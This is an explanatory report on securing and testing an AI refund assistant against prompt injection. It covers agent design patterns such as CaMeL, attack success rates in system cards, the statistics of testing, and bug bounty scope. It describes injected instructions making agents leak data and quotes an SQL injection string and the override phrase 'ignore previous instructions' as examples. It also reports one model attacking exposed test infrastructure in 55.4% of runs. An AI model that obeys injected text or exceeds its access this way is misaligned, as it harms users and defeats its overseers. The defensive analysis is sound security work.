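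The classification can also influence which tools a company buys. In October 2024, OWASP published a guide to AI security products that matched them to the risks on its list. Its newer directory has categories for generative AI security, agent security and red teaming. A company that starts its search there will find products for security risks but may need to look elsewhere for a way to measure whether the assistant's refund decisions are correct. Security vendors also sponsor the OWASP project, although that alone does not show that they influence the rankings.

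Assigning AI systems to application security also affects which results count as faults. Misinformation, which can occur without an attacker, is seventh on OWASP's 2026 list. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP considers it one of the leading risks by number of incidents. According to ReversingLabs, three-quarters of the ranking's weight comes from a vote by practitioners and one-quarter from an analysis of 6,639 incidents. Practitioners ranked misinformation relatively low, so it would probably be higher if the incident data counted for more.

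Companies that sell AI systems face the same problem when outsiders report faults to them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors' policies for handling such reports, leaves open whether AI vulnerabilities differ from traditional software flaws. It suggests that vendors may see no need for new policies if they can describe an AI fault as a breach of a traditional security goal, such as preventing an attacker from running code on their systems. At the retailer, a tester who obtains a refund larger than the purchase price can report a vulnerability, but one who finds that the assistant misreads one honest email in a thousand may have no suitable category for the report.

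## Design review when a model cannot separate instructions from data

In a design review of the retailer's support assistant, the reviewer looks for injection flaws by listing every input to the system, marking which ones the company can trust, and finding where untrusted input could become a command. The reviewer then adds a control at each of those points. This procedure works well against SQL injection but badly for a language model, because the model can treat any text it reads as a command and developers have no control that reliably prevents this.

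### How the review removes SQL injection

In the retailer's order search, a program combines two pieces of text. A developer wrote the database command, so the reviewer trusts it. The search text could come from anyone. The danger is at the point where the program pastes one into the other:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE order_number = '[search text]'`

A customer who types 1042 sees order 1042. An attacker could type `x' OR '1'='1` instead. The quotation mark after the x ends the search text early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. Because 1 always equals 1, every order matches, and the attacker sees them all.

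With a parameterised query, the program sends the database a command containing a placeholder and sends the search text separately. The command's structure is already fixed, so the database looks for an order whose number is literally `x' OR '1'='1` and finds nothing. This protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack. The reviewer mainly has to check that no outside text reaches the command by another route, as the field names did in McKinsey's Lilli.

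### Why language models have no equivalent

The model receives the assistant's prompt, including the customer's email, as a single sequence of tokens. Developers can put tags around the email to mark it as data. But the tags are tokens too, and the model has only learned to take them into account, so a sentence in the email can still affect the output in the same way as a sentence the developer wrote.

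David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, says that developers may never be able to fully mitigate prompt injection the way they can SQL injection, because models do not separate instructions from data. Developers can train models to prioritize certain instructions, mark outside text, or try to detect attacks. These methods make an attack less likely to work, but each is an attempt to add a distinction that the model itself does not make. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is especially weak, because an attacker can reword the instruction endlessly.

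David C also says that many security professionals with web experience mistake prompt injection for another version of SQL injection. A reviewer who makes this mistake may accept a filter as the fix and close the record. He suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", a program that a less privileged user tricks into using its privileges for them. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable". The company can only make attacks less likely and less harmful. If it cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he says, the system may not be a good use for a language model.

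This judgement is about how current models work, and it might not hold for a different kind of model. Better training has not removed the problem so far. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a large public competition in which all 13 leading models followed injected instructions at least some of the time. David C says SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had widely adopted databases without protecting them, and he fears that companies will repeat the pattern with AI.

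### Reviewing the refund assistant

The reviewer can't remove the flaw, so the job is to limit what a deceived model can do. David C measures the possible damage by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. Protection should therefore come mainly from deterministic safeguards, limits in ordinary code that hold whatever the model outputs.

The list of inputs is still useful. The retailer can trust the refund policy, which it wrote, and the prices and dates in the order record, but not a delivery note that the customer typed. The email is untrusted, and so is anything the model produces after reading it, including a request to the refund tool.

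The next step is to lower the assistant's privileges. David C recommends giving a model that processes someone's text only that person's privileges, a rule taken from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A customer cannot return a stranger's order or send the refund to a different bank card. Ordinary code should therefore choose the order from the customer's verified account and refund only the card that the customer used. A sender's address is easy to forge, so the retailer may need the customer to log in first.

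*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar answer for a furniture retailer's chatbot. A malicious customer could try to make the chatbot return somebody else's order. The paper suggests asking for the customer's credentials before any such action, or blocking the model's access to other customers' data for the whole session.

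The rule, if applied strictly, would prevent the assistant from issuing any refunds, because customers can request a refund but can't approve one. To keep the feature, the retailer has to give customers slightly more power than they had before. It might let the assistant refund up to $50 without a human check, once per order and never more than the customer paid. Anyone with a suitable order may then be able to get $50 by deceiving the model.

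The cap limits each refund but not the total. Someone with 200 real orders could still collect $10,000. A daily limit of $2,000 for all automatic refunds would limit losses to $60,000 over 30 days, even if nobody noticed the attack. Honest customers would have to wait for a member of staff on days when the limit was reached. Logging can help the retailer notice an attack sooner. Attackers usually need several attempts to get an injection right, so David C suggests watching for failed tool calls.

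A member of staff approves each refund above the cap. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and that even careful people can miss a well-hidden attack. The attacker may also have influenced the model's summary of the request, so the approval screen should also show the order record and the original email. A lower cap reduces the possible loss but gives staff more requests to check, which makes careless approval more likely.

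The reviewer can check these limits without deceiving the model. To test its own limits, *Bounded Agents* assumes an attacker already controls the model and inserts the attacker's tool call directly after the first legitimate one. A tester could send the refund tool a request for $5,000 on another customer's order. The code should refuse it every time, so one clean retest is good evidence, as it is for ordinary software.

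### Six ways to restrict an agent

Limits on a tool don't prevent injected text from determining which tools the model uses. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose six stricter design patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Cause a wrong choice from the list, if it is in the request itself |
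| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model with no tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer for its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools without seeing outside text, while a second reads that text and has no tools | Change the values that the second model returns |
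| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program before any outside data arrives | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's message once the model has turned it into a request | Affect that request, but not the later reply directly |

The retailer could combine several of these. A model with no tools would read the email and fill in a short form with the refund amount and a reason chosen from a fixed list. Ordinary code would then check the form against the order and decide whether to pay. A hidden instruction could make the model fill in the form wrongly, but it couldn't make the assistant look up other customers or send them messages. The attacker could do roughly what a customer can do by lying to a shop assistant.

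*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested a similar split, in which the agent that reads emails has no tool for sending them. Of 649 attacks that had all worked against a single agent, two worked after the split, and none did once the reading agent could pass on only structured fields such as sender, subject and summary. The platform enforces the split, so an attacker can't give the reading agent a sending tool by rewording the attack.

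Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that all six patterns make an agent less flexible. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, and recommend building agents for specific jobs. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this advice. In its tests, attacks on unprotected agents succeeded most often when the user left the choice of action to outside content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. An assistant that does whatever a customer requests by email is exposed in the same way, while one that can only refund, reply or pass the email to staff gives an attacker far fewer actions to choose from.

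### What CaMeL guarantees

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise some meeting notes and email the summary to a colleague. A privileged model receives only this request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has a second, quarantined model summarise them, and emails the summary. The quarantined model reads the notes but can't use any tools. The software that runs the program records where each piece of data came from and checks each tool call against the company's rules before allowing it. One rule might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read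 it.

If the notes contain a hidden instruction to copy them to an outsider, the program has no step for doing so, and the notes can't add one. This guarantee, called control-flow integrity, holds even when the instruction influences the quarantined model, so it is the closest equivalent agents have to a parameterised query.

CaMeL's guarantee is narrower than that of a parameterised query, which keeps the attacker's text out of the command. CaMeL still lets that text affect the data and the choice between steps already in the program, so an attacker could make the summary false. This gap is serious for the refund assistant, because CaMeL depends on the person making the request being trustworthy, and here the request is the stranger's email. The retailer's developers would have to write the trusted task and include both paying a refund and refusing one. A dishonest email could still push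 the program towards paying, so the retailer would still need its cap.

### What the protection costs

CaMeL makes an agent less useful mainly because the model has to plan before it sees any data. If the meeting notes say that the figures are in another file, an ordinary agent can open that file, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this drawback with five models on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step tasks in managing industrial equipment. Adding CaMeL to every agent reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across all five models, and 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models may write better plans, in which case the loss will keep shrinking as models improve, but five models are too few to be sure.

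Other tests give very different figures. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own design. Ma and colleagues compared four designs that restrict what an agent may do, and CaMeL reduced performance the most on four of five models. DRIFT, which limits tool calls to a plan based on the user's request, reduced it by 18 points on one model and 25 on another. Progent and ROPE each reduced it by no more than 7 points. Progent allows only the tool calls that a policy permits, and ROPE accepts a sensitive value, such as a payment recipient, only if it can be traced back to the user. Some of these researchers also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

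Progent did much worse in *INFUSE* (2026), where an adapted version reduced the number of tasks completed by 64–75% on three of the four models with usable results. Neither Progent nor a CaMeL-style control clearly reduced successful attacks. *INFUSE* limits this finding to its own adaptations, which worked at the command-shell level, so it doesn't show that the original designs fail. The result depends heavily on how developers fit a design to their product.

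Agents that operate a computer through its screen lose more performance under CaMeL. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design for these agents, whose plans have to allow for pop-ups, missing buttons and other surprises. The average plan needed 41 tool calls, compared with about five in a simpler benchmark. With a strong commercial model, the protected agent kept 28% of the original performance when it had a single attempt at each task, and 57% when it had five attempts and someone could pick out the successful one.

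None of these studies tested a refund assistant. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect little loss for an email assistant, because an email's contents should rarely decide which steps the assistant takes, but they didn't measure the loss. An assistant that handles only one kind of request may well lose less than the benchmarks suggest. The retailer could find out by running its past emails through both versions.

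### Weaknesses found in 2026

Research in 2026 has found several gaps in CaMeL's protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that the guarantee can fail when protected agents work together. In their test, one agent fetched job applicants' details from a database, a second summarised them, and a third sent the summary to a colleague. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database. The first two agents treated it as data, but the second pasted the summary into its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

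The repair closely resembles a parameterised query. One agent sends another its instructions in one field and any outside data in a separate field that the planning model can't read. This stopped the remaining attacks in the benchmark and reduced usefulness by another 3.2 points on average. A reviewer should check every connection between agents, because checking each agent alone would have missed this flaw.

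An attacker can also exploit the choices already in a plan, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Many plans include a step for closing cookie notices, so an attacker can disguise an advert as a cookie notice and get the agent to click it. The agent follows its plan correctly and ends up on the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues tried checking the page's code and asking a second model, but some attacks got past both checks. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) adds checks on the requests an agent sends to websites and tools. It leaves open how to check the meaning of free text inside an otherwise valid request. The refund assistant has the same problem, since a false claim that a parcel arrived broken looks the same as a true one.

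*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies a fault in how CaMeL tracks data. Suppose a program marks a customer as "approved" and changes this to "refused" only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the program skips that step, and CaMeL may still label "approved" as trusted, even though the email determined the result. Developers can fix this kind of fault because it is in ordinary code. A reviewer should still check what the software tracks before accepting the word "guarantee".

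Some newer designs try to improve the balance between usefulness and security. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds a way to verify an agent's plan before it runs. *Twin Agent* (2026) lets one agent explore untrusted material and send short hints to another agent that acts. Developers can adjust the length of the hints, and longer ones make the system more useful but less secure. In tests, *Twin Agent* kept much of the original agent's usefulness, but it offers no formal guarantee of security, so a stronger attack might defeat it.

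### Who accepts the remaining risk

Application security teams are well suited to build spending limits, account checks and restricted tools, because these protections are ordinary code. The team can also tell the retailer the worst outcome possible under each design.

The AI reviewer can't tell from the code whether a possible loss of $2,000 a day is acceptable. That depends on how much the assistant saves in staff time, how much refund fraud the retailer already tolerates, and how customers would react to slower refunds. The retailer could also have the assistant only draft refunds for staff to issue, which would cost more but leave the model with no access to money.

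These are business decisions, so they need a risk owner, a named person or team that decides whether a risk is acceptable and answers for the result. David C says that risk owners, as well as security teams, need to understand that prompt injection will remain a residual risk, one that remains after the chosen protections are in place. Without a risk owner, a security reviewer who approves the assistant's design also accepts the possible losses for the retailer, perhaps without the authority to.

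## Testing a system that fails some of the time

A release test for ordinary software can usually be pass or fail, because the code does the same thing each time. The same hidden instruction in an email to the retailer's assistant may fail ten times and work on the eleventh, so a tester learns very little from a single failed attempt. The tester needs to know how often attacks succeed, and can only estimate it.

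Before an estimated failure rate can count as a pass or a fail, someone has to decide what rate the company will accept. The tester then has to run enough tests to tell an acceptable rate from an unacceptable one, which often takes hundreds or thousands of runs.

### How often an attack succeeds in a year

The attack success rate, p, is the share of attack attempts that succeed in a stated test. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

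`1 − (1 − p)^k`

The retailer's assistant reads 240,000 emails a year. If 1 in 1,000 is hostile, that is 240 hostile emails a year. If each has a probability p = 2% of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99%, and the retailer should expect about five to succeed. At p = 0.2%, the chance of at least one success is about 38%.

A defense that blocks 99.8% of attacks would still leave the retailer with more than a one-in-three chance of a successful attack within the year. To bring that chance below 5%, the retailer would need a defense that lets through only about one attack in 4,700, or 0.02%.

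The number of hostile emails is a guess, and it matters as much as the success rate. With only 24 a year, a 2% rate also gives about a 38% chance of at least one success. If people learned the assistant was easy to fool, the number would probably rise.

### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. But an attacker who gets a polite refusal can reword the email, which may make the next attempt more likely to work. After a success, the attacker can send the same email again or share it with others. The formula therefore understates the risk from one determined person who sends 240 emails.

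Attempts can also succeed or fail together. If all 240 emails are copies of one message circulating online, most of them will probably have the same result. The average number of successes is still about five, but a year with none and a year with dozens both become more likely.

Measured rates can differ widely from what the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by Gray Swan, a security firm, on a model that Anthropic released in November 2025. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, this rate would give a 38% chance of success within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred. The measured figures were 33.6% and 63%, probably because attacks soon succeeded against the easy targets and kept failing against the rest.

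A company therefore can't reliably calculate its long-run risk from a single-attempt rate. It needs to measure success over about as many attempts as it expects an attacker to make. OpenAI does this in some of its tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its safety rules. These tests allow a set number of attempts, and the model passes only if all of them fail.

### Attack success rates published in 2026

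Developers publish many of the available figures in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both include results from a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect prompt injection. The attacks are designed to make an agent steal data, destroy files, damage a system or make unauthorised payments. None of the tests copies the refund assistant, but a hostile email would reach that assistant in much the same way as these attacks reach the tested agents.

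The table shows these results and those from Anthropic's own tests of Opus 5 in three settings. All the Opus 5 figures are for the mode in which the model reasons before it answers.

| Model and test | Attempts | Protections | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark (1,130 attacks) | 1 | None added | 0.2% | Anthropic |
| Same | Up to 15 | None added | 2.0% | Anthropic |
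| GPT-5.6 Sol, same benchmark | 1 | Those in the public service, if any | 3.1% | Anthropic |
| Same | Up to 15 | Those in the public service, if any | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra, larger Gray Swan benchmark (1,810 attacks) | Up to 15 | Safeguards on | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | None added | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | Anthropic |
| Same | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | Checks on incoming material | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios | Anthropic |
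| Claude Opus 5, operating a computer | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | None added | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | Anthropic |
| Same | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | Checks on incoming material | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, web browsing | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | None added | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | Anthropic |
| Same | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | Checks on incoming material and outgoing actions | None | Anthropic |

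A success rate means little without the number of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, resisted about 97% of single attacks, but an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20% of the time.

The protections also differ between tests, which makes it hard to compare developers. Anthropic tested its own models on the Gray Swan benchmark without extra safeguards and tested competitors through their public services, which may have included safeguards. OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on and used a larger set of attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol's 15-attempt rate is 20.0% in Anthropic's system card and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Opus 5's rate of 2.0% and Astra's rate of 8.5% therefore don't mean that Astra is about four times as easy to attack.

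Failures can also be concentrated in a few scenarios, which an average doesn't show. In the computer test without added protections, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All of them were in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was about 7.5%. If every attempt had had the same 0.54% chance, about nine scenarios would have had at least one success. The retailer cannot tell from the average whether its assistant is more like the one weak scenario or the other 13, so it has to test its own product.

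Results for one kind of task may not apply to another. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. VentureBeat later observed that Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 gave separate rates for different environments, which other developers' cards did not. A combined rate is less useful to a buyer who needs the model for only one kind of task.

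The rate also depends on the attacker. OpenAI tested its automated attacker, GPT-Red, against an older model, GPT-5.1, on scenarios that human testers had also tried. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. A company that reported only the human result would have greatly underestimated what a better attacker could do.

Fixed test sets generally overstate protection against attackers who adapt, but Anthropic says its adaptive tests give attackers advantages they would normally lack. Test attackers can practise on the scenarios and make many attempts, while a real attacker does not know exactly how a company has set up its system and risks detection with each attempt. The refund assistant may be easier to practise on than most systems, because anyone can email it and read the reply.

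Newer models are generally harder to attack. In the computer test, Opus 5's rate was 0.54%, compared with 7.14% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. As failures become rarer, testers need more runs to measure them, which makes serious testing more expensive.

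### What a test with no failures can show

Suppose a tester sends the assistant 300 different hostile emails and none of them works. If the true success rate were 1% or higher, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be at most 0.99^300, or about 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

If n independent tests produce no successful attack, the attack success rate p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from setting (1 − p)^n, the probability of no successes in n tests, equal to 5% and solving for p.

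A rate "below about 1%" is not very reassuring for the retailer. At exactly 1%, 240 hostile emails would have about a 91% chance of producing at least one success. The retailer would need 1,500 clean tests to show that the rate was below about 0.2%, and roughly 14,000 to show that it was below 0.02%, the level at which the yearly chance of a success falls to about 5%.

People can easily read too much into a result of zero, such as Anthropic's browser result, which led to The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The test made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, or 1,290 in total, and none succeeded. If all the attempts were independent, the 3/n rule would put the success rate below about 0.2%. But attempts in the same scenario are likely to have similar results. If each scenario counts as one test, the rule shows only that attacks would succeed in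 fewer than about 2.3% of similar scenarios, given ten attempts in each.

The zero result also depended on Anthropic's strongest safeguards. Without them, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios against Opus 5 and in 71 against Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model. Mythos 5 also had no failures once the safeguards were on. A retailer that builds its own assistant on a rented model shouldn't assume it has the same protection.

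In one test of whether Astra respects restrictions, OpenAI deliberately left two pieces of test infrastructure exposed. Astra never attacked them, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs. OpenAI warns that this result does not show Astra would respect every limit in real use, because the test covered only two planted targets during unusually difficult tasks.

The 3/n rule applies only to the kind of input that the tester sampled. Testing three hundred copies of one hostile email would give an upper limit for that email's success rate only. For honest mail, the retailer can take a random sample of past messages and get a fair estimate of how often the assistant makes a mistake. The retailer can't sample future attacks, so its estimate for hostile mail depends on how well the testers imitate attackers.

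### Detecting a change after a model update

Suppose the vendor updates the model and the retailer wants to know whether the attack success rate has risen from 1% to 2%. That rise would double the expected number of successful attacks. But with 300 runs on each version, the tester would expect about three successes before the update and six after, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

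A standard formula gives the number of runs needed for each version:

`n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²`

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if nothing has changed, the test will wrongly show a difference 5% of the time. The value 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the change if it is real. With rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives about 2,300 runs per version, or 4,600 in total. With only 300 runs per version, the chance of detecting the change would be less than one in five.

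Larger changes are much easier to detect. About 280 runs per version are enough to distinguish a 1% rate from a 5% rate, and switching models can change the rate by even more. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 0.93% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 and 29.7% against Claude Mythos 5. A retailer that moved from the first to the second could detect the difference in a few dozen runs. A small test after every update is therefore worth running, as long as nobody treats a clean result as proof that the rate is unchanged.

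The formula also shows why readers should be cautious about small differences in published tables. In the computer test, with the reasoning mode off, adding safeguards appeared to raise the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 0.39% to 0.43%. The difference was one extra success in 2,800 attempts, which Anthropic says cannot be distinguished from noise.

Frequent retesting also creates false alarms. If the retailer compares the model with its earlier results every month at 5% significance, and the model never changes, it has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It could repeat the test before acting on an alarm, or use a stricter significance level and do more runs.

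### Whether software testing already covers this

The same arithmetic applies outside AI. Reliability engineers run a component many times to estimate how often it will fail, and website operators set targets such as 99.9% availability. A reader could reasonably ask, then, whether AI needs a new kind of testing.

Spring and Bawa argue in *AI Red Teaming* that AI red teaming belongs within AI evaluation, which belongs within the established process for testing and evaluating software. CISA published their post on 26 November 2024, according to Baksh's *CISA urges use of traditional software evaluation framework for ‘red-teaming’ AI* (2024), and CISA lists the post among its key publications on AI.

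Spring and Bawa answer three claims about why AI evaluation must be different. The first is that AI creates safety risks as well as security risks. They point out that ordinary software does too, and give the example of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaw led to several deaths in 1986. The flaw was a race condition, an error in which operations happen in the wrong order. Race conditions can appear unpredictably and are often hard to reproduce.

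Another claim is that AI systems need special tests for reliability in new situations. Spring and Bawa compare AI systems to automated braking in cars, which has to cope with slick roads and unexpected pedestrians. Its designers consider how likely such conditions are and how large a safety margin to allow.

The last claim is that AI needs repeated trials because its behaviour varies. The paper argues in reply that all software is "fundamentally probabilistic". It cites race conditions, the deliberate randomness in cryptography, and a 2021 flaw in the NGINX web server that let an attacker take control of a machine through a tiny change in network input. It also cites Rice's theorem, by which no general method can determine whether any given program has a particular non-trivial property.

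The braking comparison supports their case well, because brake designers have to choose an acceptable level of risk for conditions they cannot fully list. The claim that all software is probabilistic is weaker. Rice's theorem limits what anyone can prove about programs in general, but a program that cannot be fully analysed can still do the same thing every time it runs on the same input. The NGINX flaw shows that software can be very sensitive to its input, which is different from failing at random. A race condition is more like a model's failures, since a tester may need many runs to see it, but a developer who finds the cause can remove it and reduce that flaw's failure rate to zero.

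Spring and Bawa accept that AI testing needs some changes, including new tools and benchmarks, but argue that a company can make them within its existing process and save the cost of running two. This is a good reason to put AI tests in the same release process as other software tests, but it does not show that application security staff already know how to run them. Their usual tests look for a flaw that is either present or absent, while reliability or quality engineers are more likely to have experience with failure rates.

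Red teaming can also be defined too narrowly. Spring and Bawa define it as an outside party's evaluation of an AI system, which would exclude tests by the retailer's own staff. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that red teams should test a system's technical components but also question the assumptions behind its design and how an organisation governs it. Such a red team might ask why the assistant needs to issue refunds at all, a question that test emails cannot answer.

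### What application security teams would need to add

To test a model properly, application security teams would need statistical skill, a way to repeat tests cheaply, agreed thresholds, and a rule for retesting when the supplier changes the model. Even a few hundred test runs would be an improvement for the many companies that have not yet attacked their own AI systems.

A team needs someone who can choose the sample, calculate the margin of error and notice when 1,290 attempts cover only 129 scenarios, but that person doesn't have to be a full-time statistician. At the retailer, a data scientist could do this for a few days around each major test. The security team would still design the attacks, since the data scientist may have little experience of how people try to cheat the company.

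Repeated runs are practical only if most of the testing is automated. The retailer could connect a copy of the assistant to a fake payment system, send it thousands of emails and have ordinary code check whether it requested a refund it shouldn't have. If each run took ten seconds, 4,600 runs would take about 13 hours one after another, and less in parallel. Free-text replies are harder to check, because a person or another model has to judge whether the assistant promised something improper.

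Outside testers already work on this scale. Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs sent Claude Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests in about 74 hours while testing its protections against misuse for hacking, and that 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained no output that an attacker could use as a weapon. Such prompts are not a random sample of independent attacks, so the 3/n rule cannot be used to claim a failure rate below 0.05%.

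The team also has to define a successful attack before it starts counting. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible successes, but Fable 5.1 did not produce a complete working attack on its own in any of them. At the retailer, a hostile email might make the assistant request a $5,000 refund that the code then refuses. The tester should record both that the model failed and that the retailer lost nothing, so that the test measures the whole product as well as the model.

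The risk owner should agree on the threshold before the test, when nobody knows which threshold would delay the launch. A usable threshold includes the maximum rate of successful attacks, the confidence level, the number of attempts an attacker gets and the protections in place. For example, the retailer might require 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of single hostile emails obtain an improper refund with all safeguards on. It could meet this requirement with 300 tests and no successful attacks. But an assistant with a true rate of 0.5%, which is acceptable, would fail that test nearly four times out of five. With about 630 tests, the retailer could allow two successful attacks and still meet the requirement.

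The right threshold depends on how much harm a successful attack could do. If ordinary code limits each refund to $50, five successes a year would cost at most $250, and the retailer might accept a rate of 2%. It would probably want a much lower rate if the same attack could reveal other customers' addresses.

A passed test applies only to the version tested. *AI Red Teaming* (2024), from MITRE, a US non-profit that advises the government, recommends continuous red teaming of AI systems in government use because these systems change and need repeated updates. The same model name may also refer to more than one version. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the figures it published at launch.

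An update can also improve one kind of behaviour and worsen another. Opus 5.5 matched or beat its predecessor on prompt injection, but it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's tests of coding and computer use. The retailer should repeat its tests whenever the supplier changes the model or its safeguards, or its own developers change the prompt or the tools. It should ask the supplier for notice of changes and for continued access to the old version while it compares the two. Without that access, the retailer can only compare the new model with the old one's stored results, so it needs to have run enough tests the first time.

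## Reporting, rating and fixing model faults

Suppose a security researcher tells the retailer that an instruction hidden in an email made the support assistant issue an improper refund in one of 50 attempts. The application security team would reproduce an ordinary flaw, rate its severity, perhaps obtain a public identifier for it, have a developer repair it, retest it and publish the details. An intermittent fault makes each of these steps harder, and the team may not even accept the report.

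### Which reports companies accept

Many software companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. A programme's rules show which faults the company treats as security problems. The table compares four AI developers. It draws on SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, the safety programme that OpenAI (2026) launched in March, and Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* and *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*.

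| Company | Accepted as a security or safety fault | Sent elsewhere or not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, or leak private information | Jailbreaks and harmful output go to the feedback tool inside each product |
| Microsoft | Prompt injection that exposes another user's data or acts on that user's behalf | Harmful output goes to a separate category, "AI derived harm". Attacks that affect only the attacker normally earn nothing |
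| OpenAI | Outside text that hijacks a user's agent, causes harm and works at least 50% of the time | Some jailbreaks go to private programmes. Those that only produce rude language or easily found information are out of scope |
| Anthropic | Flaws in its websites, applications and other internet-facing systems | Universal jailbreaks, and jailbreaks that help with hacking, have separate programmes |

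SecurityWeek reports that prompt injections are out of scope for Google's AI bounty program, but OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists a prompt injection that makes Google Home unlock a door among the qualifying bugs. Google probably judges a report by the effect of the attack. Unlocking someone's door or sending a summary of their email to the attacker qualifies, but getting a chatbot to write something offensive in your own conversation does not.

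Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives two practical reasons for excluding jailbreaks from the company's bug bounty program, neither of which implies that they are harmless. First, jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session, which makes the harm hard to assess. Second, Google rewards only the first person to report a flaw, and it can be difficult to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same.

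Other developers pay for reports of some model faults. OpenAI has doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards to $50,000. Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as a general technique that reliably makes a model break its rules, whatever the request, so a technique that worked once in 50 attempts would probably not qualify.

The attack found by the retailer's researcher would also fall well short of OpenAI's 50% threshold for prompt injection. But even a 2% success rate could lead to several improper refunds a year, so the retailer's own programme could accept any report of an unauthorised refund, however rarely the attack works.

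Reports can also get lost between companies. Microsoft tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. If a problem falls outside OpenAI's listed categories, OpenAI considers the report only if it identifies a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A fault with no single cause may not have such steps. A customer whose honest email the assistant misread would probably complain to customer service, and the people who could change the assistant might never hear about it.

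### Reproducing the fault

Testers often close a report when they cannot reproduce the flaw. If an attack works 2% of the time, a tester would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once, so ten failed attempts would be a poor reason to close the report.

OpenAI's threshold spares its staff hundreds of runs per report, but the result still depends on chance. Its announcement does not specify the number of attempts. If a tester made ten, an attack with a true success rate of 60% would have about a one-in-six chance of succeeding fewer than five times, and OpenAI could wrongly reject it.

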